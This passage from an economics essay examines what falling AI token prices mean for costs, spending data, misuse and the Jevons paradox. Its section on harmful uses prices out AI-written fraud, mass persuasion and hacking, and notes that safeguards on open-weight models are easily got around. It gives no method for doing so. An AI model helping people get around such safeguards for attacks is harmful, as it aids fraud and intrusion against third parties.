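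The self-hosted model loses money partly because the calculation uses a rent of $8 an hour for each of the five H100 chips. At October's average rent of $2.74, the chips would cost about 7% of the baseline instead of 20%, and the team would save about 6% before setup costs.

The accuracy figures are the weakest part of the study. They come mostly from multiple-choice tests, and many of the models tested are obsolete. The 25% saving in time is a rough midpoint of a few earlier studies, and better models may well save more. The study also assumes the team's workload is fixed, so it leaves out new work that cheap tokens would allow. For example, the model could investigate the roughly 792 alerts a day that never reach an analyst. With the same number of tokens per alert, this would cost about $256 a day at the study's higher prices and $2.56 at a hundredth of those prices. Whether this would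 be worthwhile depends on how many false alarms the model sent to the analysts.

Experiments limit other kinds of work. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 chemical compounds a month at $500 each, and spends $1,000 on tokens to choose them. Free tokens would cut its costs by 2%. Cheaper tokens would let the model consider more compounds, but the laboratory could still test only 100, so this would help only if the model got better at picking promising ones. Similarly, a builder who can produce a planning application overnight still has to wait for the council's decision.

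Data on business spending suggest that people still direct most AI work. If agents worked around the clock without supervision, they would use about as many tokens on Sunday as on Tuesday. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, finds that business use is stable through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, as spending on company cards does. Some of that pattern may come from customers who are also at work on weekdays, so it doesn't prove that employees' time limits the use of AI, but it would be surprising if agents mostly ran themselves.

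### Harmful uses

Criminals can often skip the checking. A company may lose customers if it sends them wrong information, but a fraudster loses little by sending a million clumsy messages, and learns which ones worked when someone pays.

Text for fraud is already very cheap. At GPT-6 Luna's output price of 50 cents per million tokens, a million different 400-token messages cost $200. Paying someone $5 an hour to write them, at three minutes each, would cost $250,000. A further hundredfold fall in price would save the fraudster only $198. The remaining costs come from reaching people, getting past spam filters and collecting the money, and those steps are probably better places to stop fraud than the price of text.

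Mass persuasion has similar costs. At the same price, a conversation in which the model writes 5,000 tokens costs a quarter of a cent, so the output for conversations with a million people would cost about $2,500. A campaign could afford to talk to everyone who is willing to talk to a model, which it can't do by paying people to knock on doors. These figures don't measure how many people would change their minds.

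The cost of hacking with a model has been measured. An attack that costs $168 in tokens would be cheap compared with the damage from an average breach, although the damage isn't the same as the attacker's profit. OpenAI can refuse such requests and ban the people who make them (AISI switched these safeguards off for its test), but nobody can do this when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months. They are also much cheaper to run, and users can easily get around their safeguards.

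GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. That is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability.

Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses in their own networks, and $168 per test is a small expense for a company. But their staff then have to repair what the model finds without interrupting the business. An attacker needs only one weakness, while the staff may have to fix dozens, so cheaper tokens could favour attackers until repairs become cheaper too.

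### Why bills rise while prices fall

A company's bill is the product of three numbers:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

If the price per token halves while tokens per task triple and the number of tasks doubles, the bill triples. Longer reasoning and agents both raise the number of tokens per task. The FinOps Foundation, an industry group for people who manage technology spending, notes that token use no longer rises in proportion to user activity, which makes bills hard to forecast. AT&T went from about 8 billion to 27 billion tokens a day after it introduced systems in which several agents work together. The price per token would have had to fall by about 70% to keep AT&T's bill the same.

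New uses raise the number of tasks. The foundation also reports that Google processed about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, up roughly 130-fold in a little over a year. Much of that growth probably came from adding AI to products that people already used.

Some companies spent more than they had planned. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the growing bill for Claude with anything customers valued.

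Part of the spending had little to do with the decision rule. Roytburg describes a fashion in the spring of 2026 for "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an engineer who earns $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Some companies ranked employees by token use, though Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings in May. Such rankings give employees a reason to run jobs that aren't worth their cost.

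Most businesses spend little on AI. SemiAnalysis cites Ramp data in which the median customer spends $136 a year per employee, while customers at the 90th percentile spend about $7,300 and those at the 99th almost $90,000. Roytburg reports that the top 1% of businesses provide about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies. Total spending therefore depends heavily on a few businesses, which cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

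### The Jevons paradox

People who expect AI spending to keep growing often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared even though James Watt's steam engine needed less coal for the same work. Fortune quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who sees the "Jevons paradox in action" in AI because companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents.

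A rise in token use doesn't establish the paradox, because people normally buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Jevons argued that people bought so much more engine power that they burned more coal in total, even though each unit of power needed less coal. The equivalent claim for AI is that total spending on tokens, or the number of chips in use, rises because each token takes less money or less chip time. If the price per token halves, use must more than double for spending to rise.

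Ramp's data fail this test for August and September 2026, when businesses used more tokens but spent about the same. Kharazian told Phillips this had never happened before. In October, spending rose 1.65% to a new peak, according to Kharazian, and the top 1% of spenders also spent more. At that rate, spending would rise 22% in twelve months, compared with the 13-fold rise in the year to January.

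The earlier boom isn't clear evidence for the paradox either. Spending grew fastest in 2025, when the average price per token was roughly steady, and slowed after that price began to fall. Better models probably drove much of the growth by making more jobs worth doing at the same price. The boom may still fit the paradox, since the price of any given quality was falling all along, which is closer to what Jevons described. Three months is also a short time to judge, because companies need time to find new uses and change how they work.

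The Vercel figures that Woolf cites fit the paradox better, and so do OpenRouter's, because spending rose while the average price fell. But both companies were probably gaining customers who had bought tokens elsewhere, so their growth overstates how much lower prices increased spending.

Token use has risen most in China. Hale (2026) reports in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* that China was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day by July 2026, about 1,000 times as many as in 2024. Spending would have stayed level only if the average price had fallen 1,000-fold, much more than the price cuts of 2026. At an average of 10 cents per million tokens, 140 trillion tokens a day would cost $5.1 billion a year, and at 1 cent, $511 million. Spending has therefore almost certainly risen, unless users get nearly all those tokens free. But AI was new to most Chinese users in 2024, and many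 would have started using it even if prices had stayed the same.

Chips are the closest equivalent to Jevons's coal, and demand for them rose in 2026 even though each chip produced more tokens than before. Chip rental prices went up, and cloud companies kept building. This fits the paradox, but much of the demand comes from research and training rather than customers' requests.
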